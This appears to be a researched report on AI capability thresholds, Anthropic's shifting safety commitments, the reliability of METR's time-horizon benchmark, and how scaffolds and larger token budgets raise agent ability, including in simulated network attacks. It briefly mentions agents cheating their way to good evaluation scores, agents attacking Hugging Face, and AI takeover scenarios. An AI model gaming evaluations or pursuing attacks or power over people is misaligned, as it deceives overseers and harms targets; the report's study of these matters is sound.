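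On 10 November Anthropic amended the filing again, this time treating the threshold as met, according to Playtech.ro's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*. 80,000 Hours says Anthropic based this on its current pace and what it expects from its next models. That is consistent with the policy, since expecting the pace to double is enough to meet the threshold. When 80,000 Hours published its account, Anthropic had said only that it was evaluating the implications.

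A share-sale filing and a safety report give a company different incentives. Investors can sue over a risk the company didn't disclose, so its lawyers have reason to mention anything that might happen. But a company that has reached its own danger threshold has to tell the public what it will do next. These incentives could partly explain why Anthropic was more forthcoming with investors in November than with the public in August, although new internal models and METR's findings could also explain it.

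### Whether help would come in time

Thresholds can prevent harm only if someone acts soon enough after a model reaches one. The Forecasting Research Institute's panellists agreed that faster progress leaves less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether warning events would lead to protective rules soon enough.

METR dates the faster pace to October 2025, about 13 months before Anthropic treated its threshold as met. At double speed, the company made roughly two years' worth of progress at the old rate in those months. Some delay was unavoidable, because measuring a pace takes several models, and METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in the early months. But a threshold based on pace will always give late warning unless the company acts on its forecasts. Late warning matters most for security, because safeguards against theft do little once someone has copied the model.

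Governments could provide a second safeguard. In Wave 9, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that this would happen by 2030. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028 and 75% by 2034. Respondents who expected an early restriction pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos and to the powers that the EU's AI Act would give regulators from August 2026. Those who expected a late one thought that voluntary restraint by companies would replace government action, and that governments usually regulate how people use a technology after its release.

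The same panel's answers imply about a 16% chance that AI will kill 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2031. Together, the median answers suggest that a government is more likely than not to restrict a release before any such disaster. That is mildly reassuring for people who expect slow progress, but less so for those who agree with Lifland and colleagues that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, because the panel gives only a one-in-four chance of a restriction by 2028.

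Restricting releases also does nothing about models that companies use only in-house, such as those speeding up Anthropic's research. If the main danger comes from AI that builds better AI inside a company, a government could block every release without addressing it.

#### What people did in 2026

The US government acted sooner than most of the panel had expected, though in a different way. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, it issued an export-control directive that suspended access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for all foreign nationals. The Forecasting Research Institute didn't count this as a restriction on release, because the models had already been released. The directive shows that a government can cut off access to a frontier model at short notice. But it excluded people by nationality, which is a poor way to address a danger that an American user or the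 model itself could cause.

*Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown. A week later, on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and wrote that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. Anthropic's official position was still that it hadn't reached its capability threshold, so Amodei raised the alarm on his own judgement before the threshold was officially met. Leaders of rival AI companies supported him, but President Trump and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed.

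Anthropic has shown few signs of slowing down since then. The company released new versions of both models on 9 November. Its filing the next day listed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, though much of that spending runs as late as 2045. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the original October filing that Anthropic won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does. He also found that its core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and that the company told investors it would lose to its rivals without this.

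The companies have kept one of the promises from September, to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. In October Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR staff would have this access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. Such access should help people notice sooner when a model has reached a threshold. The terms of access matter a lot, as METR's earlier study shows. Anthropic had the right to redact anything in that study, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would have shown rivals how to go faster.

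Evaluators can report a danger, but they have no power to stop a company. Stopping one would require a law. In August, the AI Futures Project published proposals for such a law, including a limit on the risk each company may take. Kokotajlo also testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. The Trump administration has so far encouraged AI companies to police themselves.

Existing laws rely heavily on the companies' own policies. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, says in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that such policies served as a foundation for California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Under the California law, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own policy, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so the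 maximum fine per violation equals about 12 minutes of its revenue. A company can also avoid a violation by writing a weaker policy.

### An alarm, or a line that moved

People can read the same events as evidence that thresholds work. Anthropic wrote down a definition, which gave METR and Cotra a specific claim to check. They disagreed with the company, and within five days Anthropic treated the threshold as met, nine days before its shares were due to start trading. It could have kept arguing that 1.97 fell short of 2. Without a published threshold, the August report would have been another assurance that the risk was low, with no claim for outsiders to disprove.

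Any risk report that covers a model over the threshold and has significant redactions must now go to an outside reviewer with no financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewer sees a nearly complete version and publishes an assessment.

The other reading is that Anthropic moved its thresholds as its models approached them. It has changed the policy eight times since 2023. In October 2024 it downgraded the threshold for models that can copy themselves and adapt on their own, so that reaching it no longer automatically triggered stronger safeguards, only more testing and faster preparation of those safeguards. In February the company was struggling to rule out that its models had reached the threshold for entry-level research, which is missing from the current policy. In April Anthropic made clear that doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't count as dramatic acceleration. The company wrote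 in its change log that this didn't significantly alter the policy, but in the policy's own list of changes it described "some substantive changes" to the threshold. In July it also excluded cases where AI greatly speeds up research but something else slows overall progress enough to keep it level.

The April and July changes both made the threshold harder to reach. Anthropic explains that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which the looser definitions would not have distinguished from ordinary gains in productivity. That is a reasonable aim, and Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". But even an honest company has a conflict of interest when it decides what its threshold was meant to capture while its models are close to reaching it.

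Anthropic's promise about what it would do at the thresholds has changed far more than the wording of the thresholds. In 2023 it committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Since the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic has committed to delay in only two situations. In the first, it has a model over the threshold, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make a convincing case for safety, and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases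 but doesn't promise to.

Neither situation looks likely soon. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028, so Anthropic would struggle to show that nobody is close behind. And nobody has strong evidence that all of Anthropic's competitors could contain the risk. Anthropic could therefore cross its most serious capability threshold without having to slow down, whereas the 2023 version of its policy would have required it to slow down if its safeguards weren't ready.

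Anthropic argues in its defence that if one company paused, the world might become less safe, because developers with weaker protections would take the lead and set the pace. This is a serious argument, and people who want a pause agree that the industry has to act together. But every company can make the same argument. Stelling and colleagues warned in 2025 that several developers measure their risk against their competitors', which could let standards fall across the industry with no company feeling responsible. Anthropic has put some limits on this reasoning. If it plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission, must approve the risk report.

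The evidence suggests that capability thresholds can work as alarms, but that companies may change what they have committed to do when a threshold is crossed. Anthropic announced that it had crossed one, after a delay and with outside help, but by then it had replaced the commitment that would have forced it to stop if it wasn't ready. Judging by SaferAI's scores, other companies' policies appear no firmer, and many experts would like them to be. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a field without stable scientific consensus, where new safety practices often conflict with established risk management.

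Anthropic's next publications will show how much effect the threshold still has. In the 2 November filing, the company said it was considering changes to the policy to keep humans in control of developing its models, and that it doesn't expect to be able to let Claude safely build its own successors without meaningful supervision. McCandlish promised a report "in the coming weeks" on how well the company is meeting its policy, along with new safety measures. Under the policy, the next full risk report is due by February 2027. The question for both reports is whether Anthropic had finished the security projects and monitoring it planned for this threshold by the time it crossed it. It had launched the security projects by April, but McCandlish didn't say in his November statement how far they had got.

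## Whether test scores predict what AI can do in real work

Companies test whether their models have reached a capability threshold, and forecasters extrapolate from the results to predict when future models will arrive. Both assume that a model that scores well on a test can do similar things outside it. Most of the debate over this assumption is about METR's time horizon, because forecasters have relied on it heavily.

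### From a set of tasks to a time horizon

METR estimates a time horizon by timing human experts on a set of tasks, running AI agents on the same tasks and fitting a curve to the results. The human testers have about five years' experience on average, generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and try to work as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that one very slow time can't distort much. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates, often from experts.

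Before the main runs, METR chooses a scaffold for the model and uses a small practice set to fix needless failures. Afterwards, reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated its way to a good score, and correct them. The curve METR fits is a logistic one, which can be written like this:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the time a human expert needs for a task, p(t) is the agent's chance of success, and k sets how quickly that chance drops as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is h, because p(t) is 50% when t equals h. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which p(t) is 80%, which is h × (1/4)^(1/k). That is a quarter of the 50% horizon if k is 1 and an eighth if k is 2/3, so an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours could have an 80% horizon of three hours or of an hour and a half.

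METR doesn't publish a 99% time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete 99% of the time. Measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty tasks could skew the result. Many jobs demand that level of reliability, so METR's chart omits a measure that matters to employers.

METR's March 2025 paper found that the 50% time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR released version 1.1, which has 228 tasks instead of 170 and shows faster doubling in recent years.

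| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The two versions agree over the longest period partly because METR kept its old estimates for the earliest models. The estimate for the period since 2023 is 131 days, or about 4.3 months, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days.

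Some of the faster growth comes from the new tasks rather than the models. On the new tasks, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 came out 35% and 57% lower than before, while GPT-5's rose 55%, from about 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes. These changes make the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks are an improvement, but says they probably differ a little in difficulty from the old ones. A change of scaffold also explains a small part of the difference.

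Forecasts depend on the long tasks, which are the weakest part of the test. Version 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. By the end of February, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) was calling the new set "nearly saturated", meaning that the best models could do almost all of it and the test could hardly distinguish between strong models.

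Kinniment and colleagues published METR's answer to this question in November. METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months.

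Models did much worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI ability, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. So AI performance on some kinds of work has kept to the exponential trend, but on others, including one that AI safety depends on, it isn't good enough to use.

### What one chart can support

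Suppose an agent has a 50% time horizon of 12 hours today. If the horizon doubles every d months, it will be 12 × 2^(m/d) hours after m months. The horizon after two years depends heavily on d.

| Doubling time | Doublings in two years | Time horizon after two years | In 40-hour weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.4 | About 130 hours | 3 |
| 4 months | 6 | About 770 hours | 19 |
| 89 days | 8.2 | About 3,500 hours | 88 |

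METR's chart supports all three rows. A forecaster who expects a return to the long-run average uses a doubling time of seven months, while one who thinks the change since 2023 is permanent uses about four months. A forecaster who looks only at the newest models gets a time horizon of well over a year and a half of work.

People who agree on 770 hours can also disagree about what it means. Someone worried about loss of control may take it to mean that an agent can take on a five-month project by itself. Others may think it is weak evidence of when companies could hand over such a project, because METR compares its agents with newcomers, such as freelancers who have never seen the project before, and a computer can mark most of its original tasks. Someone who already knew the project might need far less time for the same work, and real projects also involve colleagues, changing requirements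 and results that nobody can grade automatically.

The choice of trend matters much less over short periods. In its 2025 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR used the time horizon to set an upper limit on what OpenAI's models might be able to do within six months. Over six months, the horizon grows by a factor of about 1.9 if it doubles every 196 days and 4.2 if it doubles every 89. Starting from that model's 2 hours 53 minutes, the horizon would reach about 5.5 to 12 hours. An upper limit should err on the high side, so it doesn't matter much here if the test overstates what the models can do. The same error would make a forecast of when AI will replace researchers too early.

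*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, used four measures to examine whether the pace of AI progress had changed. These were Epoch's own Capabilities Index, METR's 50% horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

Any sufficiently flexible curve will fit past data well, so Epoch AI judged its curves by how well they predicted later results. It fitted eight curves to only the early data, measured how far each one missed the results of the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. The curves ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date and is the mathematical version of a "singularity". Epoch AI also checked whether leaving out a few data points would change which curve predicted best.

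Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines fit those three best, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning models brought a one-time jump, followed by progress two to three times as fast as before. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, perhaps because it allows only five attempts and no outside tools, though it also had only a year of data from before reasoning models.

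This is better evidence that progress sped up than that it keeps speeding up. The two lines imply that the pace changed once, in 2024, and has been steady since. Several curves that bend upwards fit nearly as well, and Epoch AI couldn't determine a growth rate. It also noted that the measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so developers can train a model on millions of attempts.

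### What happens outside the test

Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's chart "tells us almost nothing" about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers or threaten anyone's life. His best evidence is from METR's own 2025 paper, which scored its tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether a single mistake has serious consequences or whether other people are involved. No model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half. Witkin thinks METR should have made this its headline result.

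He also objects to how METR measured human times. By his count, 286 successful attempts covered 97 tasks in the largest group, about three people per task. METR found most of these people through its employees' professional contacts and paid them by the hour, which rewards working slowly. Solutions to about a third of that group's task families may have been on the public internet, so models could have learned them in training.

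METR also paid testers bonuses for speed, which partly offsets the incentive to work slowly for an hourly rate. If testers took twice as long as they should have on every task, correcting for this would halve every horizon but leave the doubling time unchanged. An error distorts the trend only if it grows with the length of the task or affects newer models more than older ones. Memorised solutions could do that, and so could the estimated times for long tasks, of which version 1.1 has far more than Witkin's critique covers. His 30% figure also comes from models of early 2025 or before, and the best models are much better now.

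METR has produced some of the strongest evidence that test scores overstate what AI can do in real work. In March 2026, according to METR's *Notes*, it asked software maintainers to review AI-written fixes that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half. A model that passes the tests on 80% of problems might therefore produce acceptable work on about 40%. METR adds that more human feedback could improve the AI's fixes, and human programmers also get to revise a rejected fix.

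The effect on working programmers has been even harder to measure. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers and found that AI tools slowed them down. In its follow-up, newer models seemed to speed developers up considerably, but the trial probably missed the cases where AI helps most, because some developers refused to take part or withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Such a change in about a year is hard to reconcile with the view that benchmark progress means nothing in practice.

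### Records from inside OpenAI and Google

Naam has the most direct evidence against reading the chart literally, because it comes from AI companies' own work. He calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He says estimates based on benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long, or roughly six and nine hours. He also argues that the gap is widening.

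The company data mostly support his picture of the present. OpenAI published its data in *Research acceleration* on 18 November 2026. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that between March and October, the share of tasks that agents finished without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

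METR's curve can be drawn through those numbers. Put each group of tasks at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, about 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes, and the horizons come out like this:

| Horizon on OpenAI's own tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

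This is a rough calculation from two data points a month, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range those points cover. The result matches Naam's 16 minutes exactly, but that is partly luck, because he had more detailed data and raised OpenAI's number to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools.

Naam's claim about growth depends on which success rate he chose. The horizon at 80% success barely moved in seven months, while the horizon at 50% doubled about every five months, close to METR's trend. Agents got much better at long tasks but kept failing at some short ones, perhaps because a vague request or a broken tool can ruin a ten-minute job as easily as a long one. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Naam uses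 a rule of thumb that five points double the 80% horizon. The index therefore implies a doubling every 3.7 months, but on real tasks doubling took five times as long.

The 33-fold gap partly reflects a difference in whose working time is measured. Naam acknowledges that a field expert might finish METR's tasks up to ten times faster than the general programmers METR timed. If OpenAI's estimates describe a researcher who already knows the code, the remaining gap could be as small as threefold. His benchmark figures are also converted from the index, because METR's own measurements become unreliable for tasks this long. He is therefore comparing real work with an extrapolation, though the forecasters he criticises use the same one.

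OpenAI's records depend on which tasks researchers choose to delegate. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that some of the improvement may come from changes in those choices. The records could also understate the improvement if researchers delegate harder tasks as agents get better. Average success rates also hide large differences between tasks. Agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor a training run but only 25% of those to write code for running models. Even successful agents may need human help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report from September with the same main title, found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one human intervention.

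Naam's nine-minute figure for Google covers a single period, so it can't show a trend. Google's own *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", and says that some parts of the work are becoming automated while humans remain involved.

### What customers pay for

If AI were becoming useful as quickly as its scores rise, customers should be spending more and more on it. Mowshowitz's list of topics from Patel's interview with Christiano includes the question of why revenue growth is slowing if METR says AI progress has doubled.

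One possible answer is that benchmarks exaggerate progress. The doubling METR reported is in Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes METR's own warning that an index of easily checked tasks could overstate the real improvement. Customers may have found, as the maintainers in METR's study did, that work which passes a test still needs fixing.

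But sales can lag behind capabilities, which complicates the comparison. METR's estimate includes models that Anthropic hadn't released and outside customers couldn't pay for. Companies also take time to reorganise around a new tool, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue. And slower growth in percentage terms can still mean more new money each year. If sales go from $1 billion to $10 billion and then to $30 billion, growth slows from tenfold to threefold, but the amount added rises from $9 billion to $20 billion.

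Usage inside OpenAI is some evidence about which explanation matters more. In October the median researcher there used $2,400 worth of agents a day at customer prices, 62% more than a month earlier, even though the agents often fail. People who know the tools well, and don't pay for them personally, want far more of them. If other companies follow within a year or two, slow adoption was the main cause of the slowdown. If their spending levels off even after they have reorganised, Naam's side will have a much stronger case.

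But revenue is a poor guide for estimating catastrophic risk. The agents that attacked Hugging Face brought OpenAI no revenue, and a model that speeds up research inside a company may never be sold.

### Where messy work protects people

An 80% success rate is a sensible standard for someone deciding whether to rely on AI, though it is too low for a lot of work, including work in hospitals. Attackers can succeed with much less reliable AI. A person breaking into a computer system finds out quickly whether an attempt worked, can try again, and may not care which of a thousand targets they get into. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time has an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, since METR found that GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of tasks near its time horizon. But an attacker, unlike a hospital treating a patient, can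 give up on a hopeless target and try another.

So the finding that AI struggles with messy work is less reassuring about cyberattacks than about most other dangers. Computer security has many clear signals of success, and developers need such signals to train a model. According to OpenAI's September report, on 7 August the company found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, the top level in its own safety policy, and restricted where staff could run it. At the time, OpenAI's agents were still failing at most requests to write code for running models.

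The evidence from real work gives more reason to doubt a full AI takeover. Christiano's argument depends on AI systems that can run research on their own and later hold power against people trying to take it back. Both tasks involve judgement, adversaries who adapt, and goals that nobody can check automatically, which are the conditions in which METR and OpenAI have found AI weakest. If this weakness lasts, the dates extrapolated from the time horizon are too early, and estimates of the probability of reaching the most dangerous capability level within a few years should be lower.

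It is much harder to say how long the gap will last. If real work stayed 33 times behind the benchmarks, the lag would be about five doublings, which is 20 months at one doubling every four months and almost three years at one every seven. A constant gap would delay the danger but not remove it. Naam thinks the gap is growing, which would delay the danger much longer. The OpenAI numbers support him for work that has to succeed 80% of the time, but not for work where a 50% success rate is enough.

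## What agent scaffolding adds to a model

AI often does worse in real work than on benchmarks, but benchmarks can also understate a model's abilities. Every test runs the model in one particular scaffold with a limited computing budget. With a better scaffold or a larger budget, the same model may do much more.

A model's weights stay fixed after release unless the developer updates them, but people keep improving the scaffolds around it, and running it usually gets cheaper. A test on release day can therefore miss abilities that someone draws out six months later, so a risk estimate needs to allow for them. Anthropic's 2025 safety policy, which it has since rewritten, included such an allowance. The company asked whether a model was unlikely to reach a capability threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements", meaning improvements made after the main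 training.

If the allowance turns out to be too small, a company can restrict access to the model unless it has published the weights. Anyone who has downloaded them can run the model in any scaffold developed later, and The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* points out that no lab can enforce a guardrail on a downloaded model.

Open-weight models are also closing in on the best closed ones. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that they lag by four to seven months in cybersecurity, down from six to ten through most of 2025. CAISI, the US counterpart, judged in July 2026 that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December. The allowance for an open-weight model has to cover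 every scaffold and budget that people will have for as long as they keep copies of it.

### What each part repairs

The simplest scaffold, known as ReAct, is a loop in which the model chooses an action, the software carries it out and shows the model the result, and the model chooses again. Most other parts of a scaffold exist to address predictable failures of this loop.

Tools come first. Without them a model can only guess what a program will do, whereas an agent with a command line can run the program and read the error message. More tools aren't always better. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, cite a case at the software company Vercel where cutting an agent's tools from 15 to two raised its success rate from 80% to 100%. (Researchers often call a scaffold a harness.)

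Memory helps an agent with tasks too long for its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. An agent that fills the window has to stop or lose track of what it was doing. Many scaffolds avoid this through compaction, in which the model writes a summary to replace the earlier steps. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, triggered compaction whenever the record of steps passed 130,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write.

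Planning and checking loops are meant to stop an agent from rushing into a bad approach or submitting a wrong answer. In METR's Triframe scaffold, one helper suggests a strategy, several propose the next action, and others rate the proposals before the agent acts on the best one. These loops can replace one kind of failure with another. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) compared three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks and found that Goose tended to give up when stuck. OpenHands, which has explicit checking steps, more often submitted solutions that looked right but weren't, and OpenCode more often ran out of time. The pattern was much the same with two different models.

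Repeated attempts help when an agent has been unlucky or made an early mistake. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly, and the success rate rose by 6 to 17 percentage points on five benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, the gain was 9 points without feedback and 25 points when the software marked each answer right or wrong.

Helper agents give each part of a job its own context window. A lead agent can send one helper to read the documentation and another to test the program, and receive only their conclusions. In large teams, agents also share what they learn, so that a hundred agents don't each have to make the same discovery.

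### When one scaffold replaces another

METR measures most of its time horizons with its own general-purpose scaffolds, which sceptics suspected were holding the models back. Nikola Jurkovic's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, February 2026) tested this by comparing Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code with the same model in METR's ReAct scaffold, and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex with the same model in METR's Triframe. When the results were resampled many times to allow for chance, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

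The company scaffolds may have been at a disadvantage because their makers designed them for a person who checks in now and then. GPT-5 sometimes ended its work by offering further help, even though there was no user. METR also thinks modest prompt changes could have improved the results. But when METR gave Claude Code four times the token budget, the time horizon barely changed.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which offers little more than a command line. They then reran many of the same combinations with nothing changed, a control that most earlier comparisons lacked. On the hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. On the benchmark's other tasks, the average difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent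 across four models was 0.2 percentage points.

Particular pairings of scaffold and model did matter. OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points with one model and led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with another. *SciWorkBench* (2026) similarly found that whether Claude Code or Codex did better on scientific work depended on the model and the field.

Zhang and colleagues argue the opposite, that on long tasks the scaffold often matters more than the choice between leading models. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder programming benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. This 9.5-point gap is about twice the range of scores among the six leading models with the standard scaffold.

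Some gaps like this probably come from noise or poor set-up. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which ten identical runs differed by up to 6 points, and another in which one scaffold scored 19% or 73% depending on how well the testers had connected it to the benchmark. But a 9.5-point gap is larger than reruns usually produce, and a scaffold may be able to help more on SWE-bench Pro.

The advantage of a good scaffold seems to be shrinking in programming. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that in late 2024 the best scaffolds raised success on SWE-bench by almost 40%, and new models in a plain scaffold didn't match the previous generation's best agent. By the end of 2025 the gap between plain and best scaffolds was narrowing, although AISI couldn't tell whether scaffolds had become less useful or the benchmark had become too easy.

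A scaffold can also make a model cheaper to run without improving its score, which lets an attacker make more attempts for the same money. Vats and Golev found that, with the same model, Goose solved 48% of tasks using about 28,000 tokens per solved task, while OpenCode solved 50% using about 1.15 million. Different ways of counting tokens may explain some of this gap. *BankerToolBench* (2026) likewise found that scaffolds had a modest effect on quality in investment-banking tasks and a large effect on running time.

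### Larger budgets

At least in cybersecurity, the largest untapped gains now seem to come from giving models a bigger token budget. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual number of tokens. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points to the success rate, so each further point costs more than the last. Still, an average run at the 50-million limit cost only about $10.

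AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week's work. If a test gives every task the same small token budget, an agent has enough for the short tasks but runs out on the long ones.

AISI's tests of Anthropic's Mythos Preview show that a large token budget can reveal capabilities that a smaller one would miss. One test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI gave each run up to 100 million tokens. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its results were still improving at the 100-million-token limit. No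 model that AISI tested had finished the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens.

A few weeks later, AISI tested a newer version of the same model, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower is a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had completed before. Someone who counted only named releases would have missed this improvement.

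These networks were easier targets than most real ones because they had no defenders, the model already had network access, and it faced no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, poorly defended systems, but says it can't tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

Outside cybersecurity, the gains are uneven. McFadyen and colleagues raised budgets well beyond what published tests usually allow and measured the change in average score.

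| Benchmark | Usual limit | Raised to | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million tokens | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

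Gains in programming were small partly because the usual limits are already high, but the model hardly improved at medical advice even with over 600 times the usual budget. AISI suspects that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, such as by running code or testing an exploit, and little where feedback is weak. METR and OpenAI found roughly the same divide between what agents do well and badly, so the allowance for ability that tests fail to draw out should be largest for cyberattacks and smallest for work that depends on judgement.

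### Helpers and large teams

A larger budget can also go toward running more agents. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) had a lead agent and its helpers rebuild programs from scratch, using only the documentation and a working copy that they could run but not read. The teams beat single agents but cost three to seven times as much.

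Helpers were worth their cost mainly in planning, which here meant probing the program to find out how it behaved. A team that used them only for planning did as well as one that used them at every stage, for half the money. Cheap models were good enough for planning, but they made the result worse when they wrote the code. Beyond four helpers, adding coders or checkers brought little improvement, partly because extra coders split the program into more pieces that the lead agent had to fit together. When the task came with a plan, helpers were most useful for writing code.

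Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, tested much larger numbers of agents. They gave agents 12 hours on each of 12 tasks, including formal proofs, faster code for graphics chips and finding exploits in a web browser. A program scored every attempt, and only the best one counted. Ten teams of ten agents, with each team sharing notes on a forum, beat the best of 100 lone agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. On a hard proof, the expected best score was 19 out of 100 for the lone agents and 55 for the teams. A single team of 100 did worse than ten teams of ten on all four tasks where the researchers tried it.

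They explain this with a standard approximation for the best of N independent tries:

expected best ≈ μ + σ√(2 ln N)

Here μ is the average score of one try, σ is how much scores vary between tries, and ln is the natural logarithm. A hundred lone agents get a hundred tries, but their average score is low. One huge team gets a single try, so it gains nothing from variation. Ten teams have a higher average than lone agents and still get ten tries. On a machine-learning task, a team had to average about 17 points more than a lone agent to make up for having fewer tries, and it averaged 27 more.

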